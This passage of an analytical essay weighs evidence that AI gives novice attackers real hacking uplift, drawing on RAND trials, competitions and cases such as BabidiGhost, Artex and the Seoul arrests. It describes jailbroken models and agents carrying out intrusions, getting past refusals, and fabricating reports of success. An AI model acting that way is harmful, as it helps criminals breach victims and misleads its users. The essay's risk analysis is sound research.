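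The developers' interests can also be political. In its October report, OpenAI cited its submission to the White House and described its work as part of promoting "democratic AI" (IT Brew, 2025). Anthropic's September 2026 report covers both hacking and accusations that seven Chinese laboratories copied Claude's abilities by harvesting its answers, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Several of those laboratories compete with Anthropic.

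AI developers also have a reason to play down misuse, since a company that sells a chatbot would rather not have customers think of it as a tool for criminals. In *Threat report*, heise online expressed some surprise at how bluntly Anthropic described the harm. "Nothing new" is a convenient conclusion for OpenAI, while dramatic cases are less embarrassing for Anthropic, which argues publicly that advanced AI is dangerous.

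The details in AI developers' reports, like those in security companies' reports, deserve more trust than the headlines. Anthropic's heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" is a broad claim based on a few hand-picked cases. Its statement that it had not confirmed any use of the novice's malware is more credible because it is much narrower and makes Anthropic's own story less impressive.

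### What remains of the second and third premises

A modest version of the second premise holds, which is that some novices use commercial models for hacking. Anthropic read their conversations and saw what they asked and where they got stuck, which is better evidence of inexperience than a finished program or a forum post.

On the third premise, the malware builder and the ransomware seller probably produced software they could not have written themselves. That is enough for the assistance version of a trigger, at least if the drafter doesn't discount what they could have bought instead, but not for the success version. Anthropic's September report defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, but Anthropic has no comparison group of similar attackers without AI. Its estimates rest on investigators' judgement of what a person could have managed alone. That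 judgement is hardest to make for someone who has never tried to work without AI.

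## Experiments on whether AI helps novices attack

A randomised trial measures whether AI helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't, instead of relying on an investigator's judgement. Researchers recruit people, randomly choose who gets AI, and set everyone the same tasks. Skill and motivation should then be about equal in the two groups, so if the people with AI do much better, the AI is probably the reason. Outside a trial, people who attack with AI have chosen to use it, and they may be more motivated or skilled than those who haven't.

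A trial also counts the beginners who fail. Suppose 1,000 beginners attack with AI and 1,000 without, and 50 in each group succeed, so AI makes no difference. An AI company then searches its records, finds 20 of the 50 who succeeded with its model, and publishes their stories. The stories are true, but the company has no records of the 50 who succeeded without AI, so readers will naturally credit the AI.

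*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) has a similar limit, because it studied only one novice. She was one of the two researchers, an undergraduate with about six years' experience running computer systems but none in hacking. She used an AI agent on five challenges from Austria's national hacking competition. The researchers compared her results with those of people who had attempted the competition's challenges the year before, but decided against a statistical test because they had only one participant. The agent seemed to help by giving her an overview of an unfamiliar field and a structure for her work.

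### RAND's trial with chatbots

UK AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to test how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Their 157 participants included novices and "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants used leading AI models of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI.

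The tasks covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, and included three complete attack chains. On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without, compared with a difference of 5 points for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

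AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than a boost at every step. If a later stage is the bottleneck, this help adds few completed attacks. It could still add attackers, since beginners who make progress in the first hour are less likely to give up. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that companies prepare for more persistent attackers.

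Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences weren't significant either, and they are harder to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish, their times would make the speedup from AI look smaller than it was.

The models' safeguards also hindered the novices. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The novices might have done better with an equally capable uncensored model, though at the end of 2025 the available uncensored models were weaker than the leading commercial ones.

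### What "not significant" leaves open

It would be a mistake to conclude from this trial that AI doesn't help novices. A small trial can easily miss a large effect, as some illustrative figures show. Suppose 40 novices had AI and 40 didn't, which is roughly what 157 participants would give if half were novices. Suppose also that 20% finished the easiest chain without AI and 38% with it. Only the 18-point difference comes from the real trial. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if researchers repeated the trial many times, is

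SE = √(0.20 × 0.80 / 40 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 40) ≈ 0.099

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 19.5 points, either side of the 18-point result, from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 37.5. Because the interval includes zero, the result is "not significant". But a true gain of 36 points, which would raise the success rate from 20% to 56%, fits these figures about as well as no gain.

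More participants would narrow the interval. The table's last column gives the chance that a trial would find a significant difference if the true gain were 18 points.

| Novices in each group | 95% interval around an 18-point gain | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −1.5 to 37.5 points | 44% |
| 96 | 5.4 to 30.6 points | 80% |
| 200 | 9.3 to 26.7 points | 98% |

So with 40 in each group, researchers would miss a real 18-point gain more often than they found it.

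The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the uncertainty of two differences. If the technical groups also had 40 people each and about half of them finished, the novices' extra gain would be 13 points, plus or minus about 29. Aguirre and colleagues are right to call this only "limited evidence" that novices gain more.

The failures on the harder chains are more informative. If none of 40 novices with AI completed a chain, the true success rate would probably be no higher than about 7%. Nearly everyone in the real trial failed these chains, which rules out a large uplift on those attacks, at least for people using 2025 chatbots for a day. This is the trial's firmest finding, and it counts against the objector's third premise for that generation of tools.

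### RAND's retest with agents

That finding soon went out of date. In June 2026 Sperisen and colleagues published a retest that gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, while participants in the original trial had eight hours. Model use for the whole set cost less than $20.

The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful knowledge of hacking. They supervised the agent only a little, to get past hung processes. They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve challenges that had defeated both novices and technical participants.

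The retest is very good evidence about the agent but only indirect evidence about novices, since none took part. The researchers who ran it knew the challenges, so they could probably recognise a hung process or a false report of success more easily than a beginner. Still, they did so little that it's hard to see where a lack of hacking knowledge would have stopped someone else. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installing the software may put some people off, but point out that a chatbot can explain how.

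The targets are a bigger reason for caution. Nobody was defending them, whereas a real company may notice an intruder and shut the intruder out. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, and note that AI may be helping defenders too, which a test of attacks alone can't measure. Practice challenges are also designed to be solvable, but a novice who picks a real company has no guarantee of finding a way in. Such challenges also don't usually require the attacker to avoid the police or turn stolen data into money.

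In at least one run, the agent also found progress that a different AI model had left on the target, and used it to save time and money. The researchers consider this a separate danger, because agents could do the same on real systems that their owners have only partly repaired.

In a newer test, two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company network in which UK AISI had planted no route for an attack, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network imitates that of a company producing sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models worked autonomously, so this was again a test of AI rather than of novices with AI. But it weakens the objection to the retest that agents can only solve puzzles that someone has set for them.

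The abilities in RAND's retest are now also available outside Anthropic's models. CAISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, so novices could probably get comparable help even if Anthropic withdrew Opus 4.6.

### Progress short of a finished attack

Other experiments have measured how far people get as well as whether they finish. This makes small effects easier to detect, but an extra step is less useful to an attacker than a completed attack.

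*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, which Meta ran with its open-weight model Llama 3 405B. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. They first attempted a hacking challenge with only internet access, then a different challenge with both internet access and Llama 3. Meta recorded how long they took and whether they completed each of three phases: exploring the network, identifying a possible flaw and exploiting it.

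*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports "insignificant uplift" for both groups over the internet alone. Everyone had AI in the second stage, so practice could have made the AI look more useful than it was, and tiredness could have made it look less useful. Meta also required all participants to be familiar with the Linux command line, which many beginners are not. Llama 3 is now far behind newer models people can download.

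In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied people closer to those the objector has in mind. They designed eight tasks that an unskilled, opportunistic attacker might realistically try, and had experts check that each step was feasible. Then 38 novices made 101 attempts at these tasks, some with code written by AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet.

Novices with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). The interval excludes zero, so the gain is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The group with the code also did better on seven of the eight tasks.

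A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% expected if the code made no difference. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few for this analysis to detect the effect.

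They also found that weaker performers gained more. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain may be regression to the mean. If the researchers ranked people by how they did without the code, some would have ranked low because of a bad day and improved on the next task anyway.

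Among experiments on 2025 chatbots, this one best supports the third premise. It is enough to meet the assistance version of a trigger, even one that counts only help beyond an internet search, but not the success version, because its main result concerns steps of an attack rather than completed attacks.

Refusals also seemed to be less of an obstacle in this study than in RAND's trial. Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused the individual steps of a task, even when the same models recognised safety concerns in a separate evaluation. How much refusals hinder novices may therefore depend on how they ask.

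### What hacking competitions add

Competitions involve many more people than trials, but participants choose whether to use AI. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. The teams competed on 36 challenges over three days in November 2025. Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, found that 87 of the AI teams (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the human-only teams (46%).

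The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, on average across the challenges. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio was only 1.69, and the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* also reports that the AI teams' advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams.

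This seems to agree with RAND's larger estimate for novices, but whether novices gain more than experts can depend on whether a researcher measures the gain as a ratio or in percentage points. Suppose AI raised weak teams' solve rate from 5% to 16% and strong teams' from 40% to 68%. The weak teams would have the larger ratio, 3.2 compared with 1.7, but the strong teams would have gained 28 percentage points and the weak teams only 11.

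The pattern is reversed for speed. The top AI teams completed challenges about four times as fast as the top human-only teams, whereas Hack The Box's press release says that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower because they often got stuck in unproductive loops. The figures for the average team conflict. The company's briefing reports that AI teams were 43% faster among all teams that solved a challenge, while Help Net Security reports that they were slightly slower.

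The larger problem is that Hack The Box calls this a "controlled comparison" but describes no random assignment. Some AI teams were probably far from novices, since at least one of the best-performing agents was a proprietary security product. Among the human-only teams, 517 solved nothing, and many of them may have tried one challenge and left. Either problem could make AI look more useful than it was.

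Skilled teams may be quicker to adopt AI. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in a later competition, in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had an account for an AI agent, compared with 33 of the top 100. The company warns that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results. If strong teams are more likely to use AI, comparing users with non-users will overstate what AI adds.

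*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied how 41 competitors in a 24-hour university competition used an assistant based on Claude models, and collected 2,299 messages. Of the competitors who had no experience with hacking or AI, 85% solved at most one of the 17 challenges. The study had no comparison group without AI.

People who knew little about hacking but had a lot of experience with AI did much better, and 91% of them solved several challenges. Tang and colleagues suggest that AI made up for their missing knowledge. However, they measured experience with AI by asking how many security challenges people had already solved with it, so this group had practice at this kind of task and weren't complete novices.

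The messages show how beginners get stuck. Competitors often pasted in the whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. They then ran whatever it suggested and reported the output, typically within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. When the assistant took a wrong approach, novices tended to follow it. Some of the weakest teams kept asking for the whole solution, which worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' requests in general.

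Refusals also fell mostly on inexperienced users, whose conversations contained 91% of them. One competitor had bluntly asked for a target's social security number.

Some beginners did benefit. One competitor with no hacking experience kept asking the assistant to explain things, used the answers to give it better tasks, and solved several challenges. The competitor said they couldn't have solved them alone, which nobody can check without a control group. They also said their greatest limitation had been not knowing what to ask, which fits the rest of the data well.

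### Why chatbots and agents gave such different results

RAND's novices mostly failed with AI, but a few months later RAND's researchers succeeded with it on the same challenges while doing very little themselves. This is probably partly because a person using a chatbot is often the bottleneck. They have to describe the problem, carry out the advice and notice when it is wrong, while an agent does most of this itself.

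Tang and colleagues' competition allows a fairly direct test of this idea, because they also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges with the same Claude models the competitors had. The best agent would have come second among the human teams, after about four hours and for less than $100. With Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial, the same agent would have come fifth. RAND's challenges were different, but some of its novices probably had a model that could do a good deal more than they got it to do.

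Researchers have seen the same thing in biology. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on computer-based biology tasks. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

Better models are the other part of the explanation. Tang and colleagues' best agent scored 4,900 points, but only 1,100 when it ran on the older and weaker Claude Haiku 3.5. UK AISI tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 with Opus 4.6 (February 2026). RAND changed both the model and the way of using it, so its retest can't show how much each contributed.

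A negative result from a trial becomes outdated as quickly as the models it tested. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the conversations from a 2025 trial in which AI had not helped novices much with laboratory work. The models of the time had often given incorrect advice, and models from 2026 gave better answers. The apparent limit on how much AI can help novices was therefore partly due to the particular models tested.

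Agents also let novices get better results by paying for a longer run, whereas with a chatbot they have to learn to ask better questions. UK AISI found that raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and that doing so required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent.

The trials don't show that the chatbots of 2025 met the success version of a trigger. The agents of 2026 very probably do on undefended practice targets, because beginners could hardly finish the harder chains before and an agent now needs almost nothing from its user. But this is an inference from what agents do for researchers, since none of these experiments compared novices using a 2026 agent with similar novices who lacked one.

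Such a trial could be small. If 2% of novices complete a hard chain at the baseline and half complete it with an agent, the sample-size formula used for the success version gives about ten people per group. The formula is rough for numbers this small, but 20 per group would be plenty. Adding defenders who try to stop the attack would raise the cost, and would probably require more participants if the defenders reduced the agent's advantage.

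## Attacks carried out by low-skilled people with AI

In real attacks, unlike in the experiments, the targets have owners who may notice an intruder, and the attackers aren't researchers. But real attacks have no comparison group, so we have to use the attacker's skill, what the AI did, and which attack tools were already public to infer what the attacker could have done without AI.

### BabidiGhost

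The security firm SOCRadar gave the name BabidiGhost to a French-speaking criminal who left his server's files open to the internet. Investigators rarely get evidence this direct, because the files included his orders to an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) summarises what SOCRadar found. Over nine days in November 2026 he typed 1,801 orders in ordinary language. The agent wrote the programs that looked for weaknesses, broke in and copied data, and it went after more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. Faisal (2026), in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*, quotes one order: "Make me 13 files of 1,000 full records with IBAN, nice and tidy." (An IBAN is a bank account number.)

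SOCRadar examined 14 of the targets closely. The agent breached two of them, partly breached three and only scouted five, while the other four resisted it. It stole an insurer's customer database and about 8.6 gigabytes of files belonging to 13 town halls. ThreatRoundup describes no bank robbery, despite Faisal's headline. The agent found 49 bank addresses on the internet but couldn't reach any of them.

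A week later SOCRadar described a much larger campaign, based on a second server. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reports that in four weeks the agent took over 1,093 servers running Metabase, a program companies use to view their databases. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026) reports that the agent tried 19,979 servers, which makes its success rate about 5.5%. The agent also gained full control of videoconferencing equipment at a United Nations office in Kenya, and of the system that manages users and computers at a French local government body. SOCRadar found no zero-days in any of these attacks.

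The agent program, Nous Hermes Agent, ran on DeepSeek's "deepseek-flash", a cheap model that he reached over the internet. The recorded bill for the model was about $27, or roughly two and a half cents for each Metabase server, not counting the cost of at least 15 virtual servers he also used. SOCRadar describes a jailbreak rather than a model with altered weights. With the jailbreak, the model refused only 41 of 5,779 requests in the nine days covered by the first report.

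Because he depended on a hosted model, someone could cut him off by revoking the key that gave the agent access to it. Somebody did so on 14 November, and the activity SOCRadar had been following stopped. But he was still giving orders on the second server on 25 November.

SOCRadar first rated the attacker's skill as low, then as low to moderate after seeing the second server. He couldn't find files that the agent had made for him, and he exposed his own server, though skilled criminals are sometimes careless too. Faisal also mentions his misspelled French, but spelling is a poor measure of technical skill. On the other hand, he took over a stranger's server on 16 October and then used it to run the agent. The agent wasn't on that server yet, so it can't have carried out the takeover from there, although a copy running elsewhere might have.

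He also may not have worked alone. A French-speaking group called BlackHatSect0r had already used the same agent, model and jailbreak, so he didn't have to combine them himself. SOCRadar's second report lists BlackHatSect0r among the names he operates under, so the group's more skilled members may have helped him.

He worked hard, giving 1,801 orders at a rate of 200 a day. Aguirre and colleagues had recommended after their trial that companies prepare for more persistent attackers, and he fits that description better than that of someone who names a target and leaves the AI to carry out the attack.

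### What he could have done without the agent

Attackers had been exploiting the Metabase flaw since at least August, and code for doing so was public. Someone with a list of servers can run such code against all of them without any AI. The number of takeovers is then

takeovers = servers tried × share still vulnerable × chance that the attack works on a vulnerable server

If 6% of the 19,979 servers were still vulnerable, that would be about 1,200, and the agent's 1,093 takeovers would be about nine in ten of them. A public program that worked on only half of the vulnerable servers would have taken over about 600. AI would then have added fewer than 500 takeovers for a person able to run that program, but all 1,093 for a person who couldn't. BabidiGhost may well have been unable to run it, since he had trouble finding his own files, but nobody can check this.

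AI probably helped him more after the agent had broken in. A ready-made exploit for a known flaw usually just gets an attacker into a system, and a beginner may not know what to do next. At the insurer, the agent found database passwords, copied every table and left itself a way back in. At the French local government body, it took over the whole organisation's user accounts, which also requires several connected steps. These actions are the best evidence in the case that AI let him do something a ready-made exploit would not have.

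The confirmed profits look small compared with the number of break-ins. The agent delivered 7,647 emails in Belgium demanding payment of a fake fine and captured at least seven payment cards, about one per 1,100 emails. The attacker may have earned more by selling the stolen data, which included social security and bank account numbers.

SOCRadar sells security services, so it benefits somewhat from alarming cases. But its figures come from the attacker's own machines, and it counted only results that other evidence supported, because the agent had made up results at least once. The BabidiGhost case is therefore stronger evidence for the objector than anything in Anthropic's reports, which have no case with both a clear novice and a confirmed victim. It is still unclear how much of a novice he was and what he could have done with public tools alone.

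### Artex and the official warnings

Artex, one of the two free programs in Sabin's reporting, runs agents that attack whatever target the user names. It has no AI model of its own, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), so users connect it to one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Like the wrappers that criminals sell, it improves whenever the model behind it does.

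DeepSeek's Flash models are the most common on the attackers' copies that researchers have examined, and BabidiGhost seems to have used a model from the same family. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of ability and cost and their lack of visible safeguards. These attackers evidently didn't need the most capable model available.

According to the FBI, the developer published Artex on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 and said it was for authorised security testing. On 8 October, after reports of criminal use, the developer took it down and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). This did little to stop it from spreading, as people had already made copies and there is also a commercial version. A later count found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the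 internet, 7,596 of them first seen after the removal, though some belonged to researchers and professional testers.

The official statement that most helps the objector is the FBI's alert of 13 November, which warns that Artex lets "threat actors with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. This describes what the program makes possible, but the FBI's two main examples don't show that a beginner has done it. One is a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which criminals took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The other is an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. The known users of Artex include skilled groups. *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* ("Has the era of 'AI hacking for everyone' arrived?"; Park, 2026) reports that Microsoft has linked attacks on hundreds of organisations to a hacking group connected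 to China.

It is also unclear how far the ConnectWise attack got. In the copy of the alert on the FBI's own site, the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprinted the alert six days later, instead has "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts, which could all have failed.

The FBI issued a broader warning on 5 December about the use of such programs to attack governments, police and critical infrastructure. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI named no victims. Choosing a target and supervising an agent take less knowledge than writing an exploit, so novices could be among the attackers, but the report gives no evidence that they are.

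The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre tested Artex in a laboratory, where the program took control of an outdated GitLab server in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). Companies use GitLab to store and manage their program code. Hardly any attacker would find that attack too slow or expensive. To learn how much Artex helps novices, though, the centre would have to compare its time with that of beginners who have only a public exploit for the same server. If the flaw was old enough, beginners with such an exploit might have been faster than Artex.

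The centre has also joined the Dutch police, prosecutors, intelligence services and other government bodies in a more general warning, NCSC-NL's *AI is accelerating and amplifying threats*. They expect AI to increase the number, scale and complexity of attacks. That increase could happen even if all the attackers were professionals.

### The Seoul arrests

One Artex user whose background is known allegedly led a group that police in Seoul announced in October 2026 they had caught. Yoo (2026), in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* ("'Anyone can hack' becomes reality"), reported that he had no degree in information technology and had used AI to steal 8.2 million records. Police say the seven suspects broke into more than 90 organisations over 13 months, including hospitals, universities, golf courses and private schools.

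The 32-year-old had studied arts and sports, and told investigators that he learned hacking from YouTube videos and blogs. But he had also spent three years, from 2019 to 2022, carrying out mock attacks for a security company. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports, citing police, that he learned hacking skills in that job.

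If the police's account is right, his first year of alleged crimes confirms that he wasn't a novice. According to Park, he began by running a program himself that searches websites for vulnerabilities, and started to use generative AI in earnest only at the end of August 2026. By then the group had broken into about 30 organisations.

From the end of August he combined Artex with a coding agent. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* ("South Korea's first AI-assisted hacking case"; Ho, 2026) gives the dates needed to compare the two periods.

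| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to August 2026 | 31 August to 13 October 2026 |
| Length | About 12 months | 44 days |
| Organisations breached | About 30 | 60 |
| Breaches per 30 days or month | 2.5 | 41 |

That is a sixteenfold increase, but AI may not account for all of it:

- He became less selective. Park reports that the attacks grew indiscriminate once he relied on AI, and he may have chosen easier targets than before.
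- By late August he had a year of practice on South Korean companies, and perhaps a list of sites he had already looked at.
- Police had been arresting his accomplices since July. He may have hurried, or worked longer hours, because he expected to be next.
- Newly published flaws may have made many sites vulnerable at about the same time.
- The earlier count may be too low. Only 15 victims had reported a breach, so police must have found most of the others themselves, and recent attacks may have left better records.

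The last of these can't explain much by itself. If the group had breached 41 organisations a month throughout its first year, the total would have been about 490, and police would have missed about 460 of them. The arrests could also have hindered him, since he had fewer people to help him just when the number of victims rose. AI probably accounts for a good part of the increase, though nobody can say how much of that part is due to the AI model and how much to ordinary automation.

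The police count victims but not attempts, so their figures don't show whether each attack became more likely to succeed. Suppose he had attacked ten organisations a month without AI and broken into a quarter of them, then attacked 400 a month with AI and broken into a tenth. His breaches would have risen from 2.5 to 40 a month while his success rate fell. AI would have made him much more dangerous, but a trial that measured only success rates would have shown him doing worse with it.

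He also made little money from it. Park reports that the group demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, and that only one paid, handing over 300,000 won (roughly $230). He completed dozens of attacks with AI if data theft counts as a complete attack, but the group managed only one in 13 months if a complete attack requires successful extortion.

The Seoul police concluded that AI is lowering the barriers to cybercrime. More specifically, Ho reports, they said that an attack on this scale used to take an organisation of hackers and now takes one hacker with AI. The case supports that claim fairly well, but the claim is about how many attackers a campaign needs, not how much training each of them needs.

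### Disappointing and exaggerated cases

Other attackers have gained less from AI. In May 2026 Trend Micro found the exposed files of a Russian-speaking fraudster who had been targeting supporters of Donald Trump and believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory. He worked mostly by hand from 2021 to 2025, then began using a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini, according to Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026). The AI helped him spread malware, run financial scams, impersonate an American veteran and maintain a Telegram channel with about 17,000 followers.

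Despite all this activity, he cracked only 29 administrator accounts on WordPress sites, broke into one company and emptied one cryptocurrency wallet. Trend Micro concluded that AI makes it cheaper to operate on a large scale but doesn't guarantee success on that scale. He had several years of experience in fraud before he used AI, and someone who also had to learn fraud would probably have done worse.

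People who describe an attack also sometimes credit AI with more than it did. The security firm ZeroFox examined claims about an unidentified criminal who had used AI at several stages of developing ways to evade security software. It judged that a person very likely directed the work throughout and that AI probably sped up development and testing. The evidence did not support claims that the AI had acted by itself. ZeroFox also describes a seller who in May 2026 advertised a custom AI for finding and exploiting flaws, and who will probably not advertise it again because customers on the forum complained about AI malware.

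AI agents' records can also exaggerate what the agents achieved. Amazon used decoy servers to capture the records of agents that were searching for keys to AI services, and it has moderate confidence that these agents ran on Artex. According to The Hacker News (2026), the records describe using stolen keys to pay for the search for more keys, but Amazon can't verify the reported results. Since BabidiGhost's agent is known to have made up results, an agent's record of a successful theft is poor evidence that it happened. An unskilled user may also believe a false record and waste time on break-ins that never happened.

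### Known vulnerabilities and public attack tools

Where investigators have established how these attackers got in, it was mostly through published flaws, weak or stolen passwords, or services left open to the internet. The insurer that BabidiGhost's agent robbed had not fixed a Metabase flaw from 2023. ThreatRoundup reports public exploits for that flaw in 38 GitHub repositories and in Metasploit, a free attack toolkit that security testers have long used.

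Most of the 1,093 takeovers used a newer flaw that was already public. BabidiGhost's files identify the flaw, although SOCRadar has not independently confirmed this. In *Unauthenticated SQL Injection in Metabase (CVE-2026-72898) Exposes Thousands of Self-Hosted Instances*, Miller-Osborn (2026) warned on 12 August that attackers were already exploiting it and that thousands of servers were unpatched. SOCRadar's evidence on BabidiGhost starts two months later.

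So a novice without AI could have downloaded an exploit, much as MPack's customers bought theirs in 2006. The AI agent's advantage is that it can choose the exploit, correct it when it fails, and carry on with the theft afterwards. That help goes beyond the baseline, and it is enough to meet the assistance version of a trigger even if the drafter discounts free tools. To show that it also meets the success version, the objector would have to know how people with BabidiGhost's skills did against the same servers using only public exploits.

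The two months' delay also makes it harder to judge the harm. Other criminals may already have copied some of the 1,093 databases, since data thieves don't usually fix the flaw they used. If so, BabidiGhost's theft added less harm than it would have if he had been the first to take the data. Still, many servers were open to him after two months of public warnings, which fits Sanabria's view that there have been too few attackers to exploit all the easy targets.

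Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, about an attack on a common brand of firewall, concludes that AI makes attacks more efficient at scale but does not replace the skill to exploit flaws. SOCRadar's account of an attacker who couldn't find his own files seems to contradict this. The two are easier to reconcile if that skill is mostly needed for well-defended targets, since other people have already worked out how to exploit the flaws in an unpatched server and published the method.

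BabidiGhost's failures support the same conclusion. His agent wrote 11 programs to get past logins that required a one-time code, and all of them failed. It couldn't reach the banks' systems because they accepted connections only from approved addresses. Both precautions are old and fairly cheap, and would also have stopped most beginners with a downloaded exploit. The agent's results therefore probably depended at least as much on how many owners had neglected such precautions as on its hacking skill.

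## How common AI-assisted novice attacks are

The objector's fourth premise is that novices commonly achieve more with AI. "Commonly" could mean that there are many reports of novices attacking with AI, that such novices make up a large share of attackers, or that they cause a large share of the damage. Each meaning needs different evidence, because one can be true without the others. Reports can multiply just because security firms have started to look for AI, and one person with an agent can break into hundreds of systems while remaining one attacker among thousands.

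| Meaning of "common" | Data that bear on it | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Many reports | Lists of published incidents | Attacks that nobody noticed or wrote up |
| A large share of attackers | Studies of criminal forums | Attackers who don't post |
| A large share of damage | Breach surveys, crime figures, counts of exploited flaws | Usually, who the attackers were and whether they used AI |

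### Published reports

In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026), who writes a newsletter on security and technology, describes a website he built to find out how much attackers use AI. The site, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists published attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or credibly may have. By 17 November it listed 289.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI carried out some of the work itself |
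|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 200 reports, two and a half times as many as 2025. But the yearly totals don't separate novices from other attackers. All five entries for 2023 involve faked voices or faces, including a staged kidnapping and fraudulent loan applications. Five of the entries for February 2024 cover state-linked groups that used ChatGPT.

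A few entries do concern beginners. One appears to be about the malware builder whom Anthropic described in 2025. The site grades the evidence that someone used AI, and it gives this entry its highest grade, "confirmed", although Anthropic had not confirmed that the malware reached a victim. Two Japanese cases from early 2025, in which teenagers apparently used programs written with AI, have the lowest grade, "suspected".

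Most entries also rest on a single source. Of the 289 attacks, 201 were reported by one publisher and 57 by two or more independent publishers, while the other 31 appear only in another incident database. Nobody has named the model used in 170 of the attacks, so it's impossible to tell how many involved criminal chatbots or open-weight models.

The count could also be too low. Each entry is one operation, so BabidiGhost's 1,093 Metabase takeovers would count once. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says that AI often leaves no trace in the data security firms collect, and that the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any firm can prove. In May 2026 Sophos found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents to develop malware, but only because the attacker had left the development files on a device Sophos could examine. That attacker was hardly a novice, though, and hidden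 use of AI by skilled people would raise the total without supporting the objector's case.

Growth rates can make the trend look more certain than it is. *Dark AI* (2026), from the Russian security firm BI.ZONE, reports that AI-assisted targeted attacks rose by 93% in 2025 and then threefold in early 2026. The announcement doesn't give the number of attacks, so the 93% could be a rise from 14 to 27 or from 1,400 to 2,700.

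Miessler also keeps an index of free programs that, like Artex, run AI agents for hacking. Of the 154 programs listed, 14 have turned up in real attacks and seven in confirmed breaches. The index is evidence that attackers can get these programs, but for most of them there is no evidence that attackers use them.

### Criminals' opinions of AI tools

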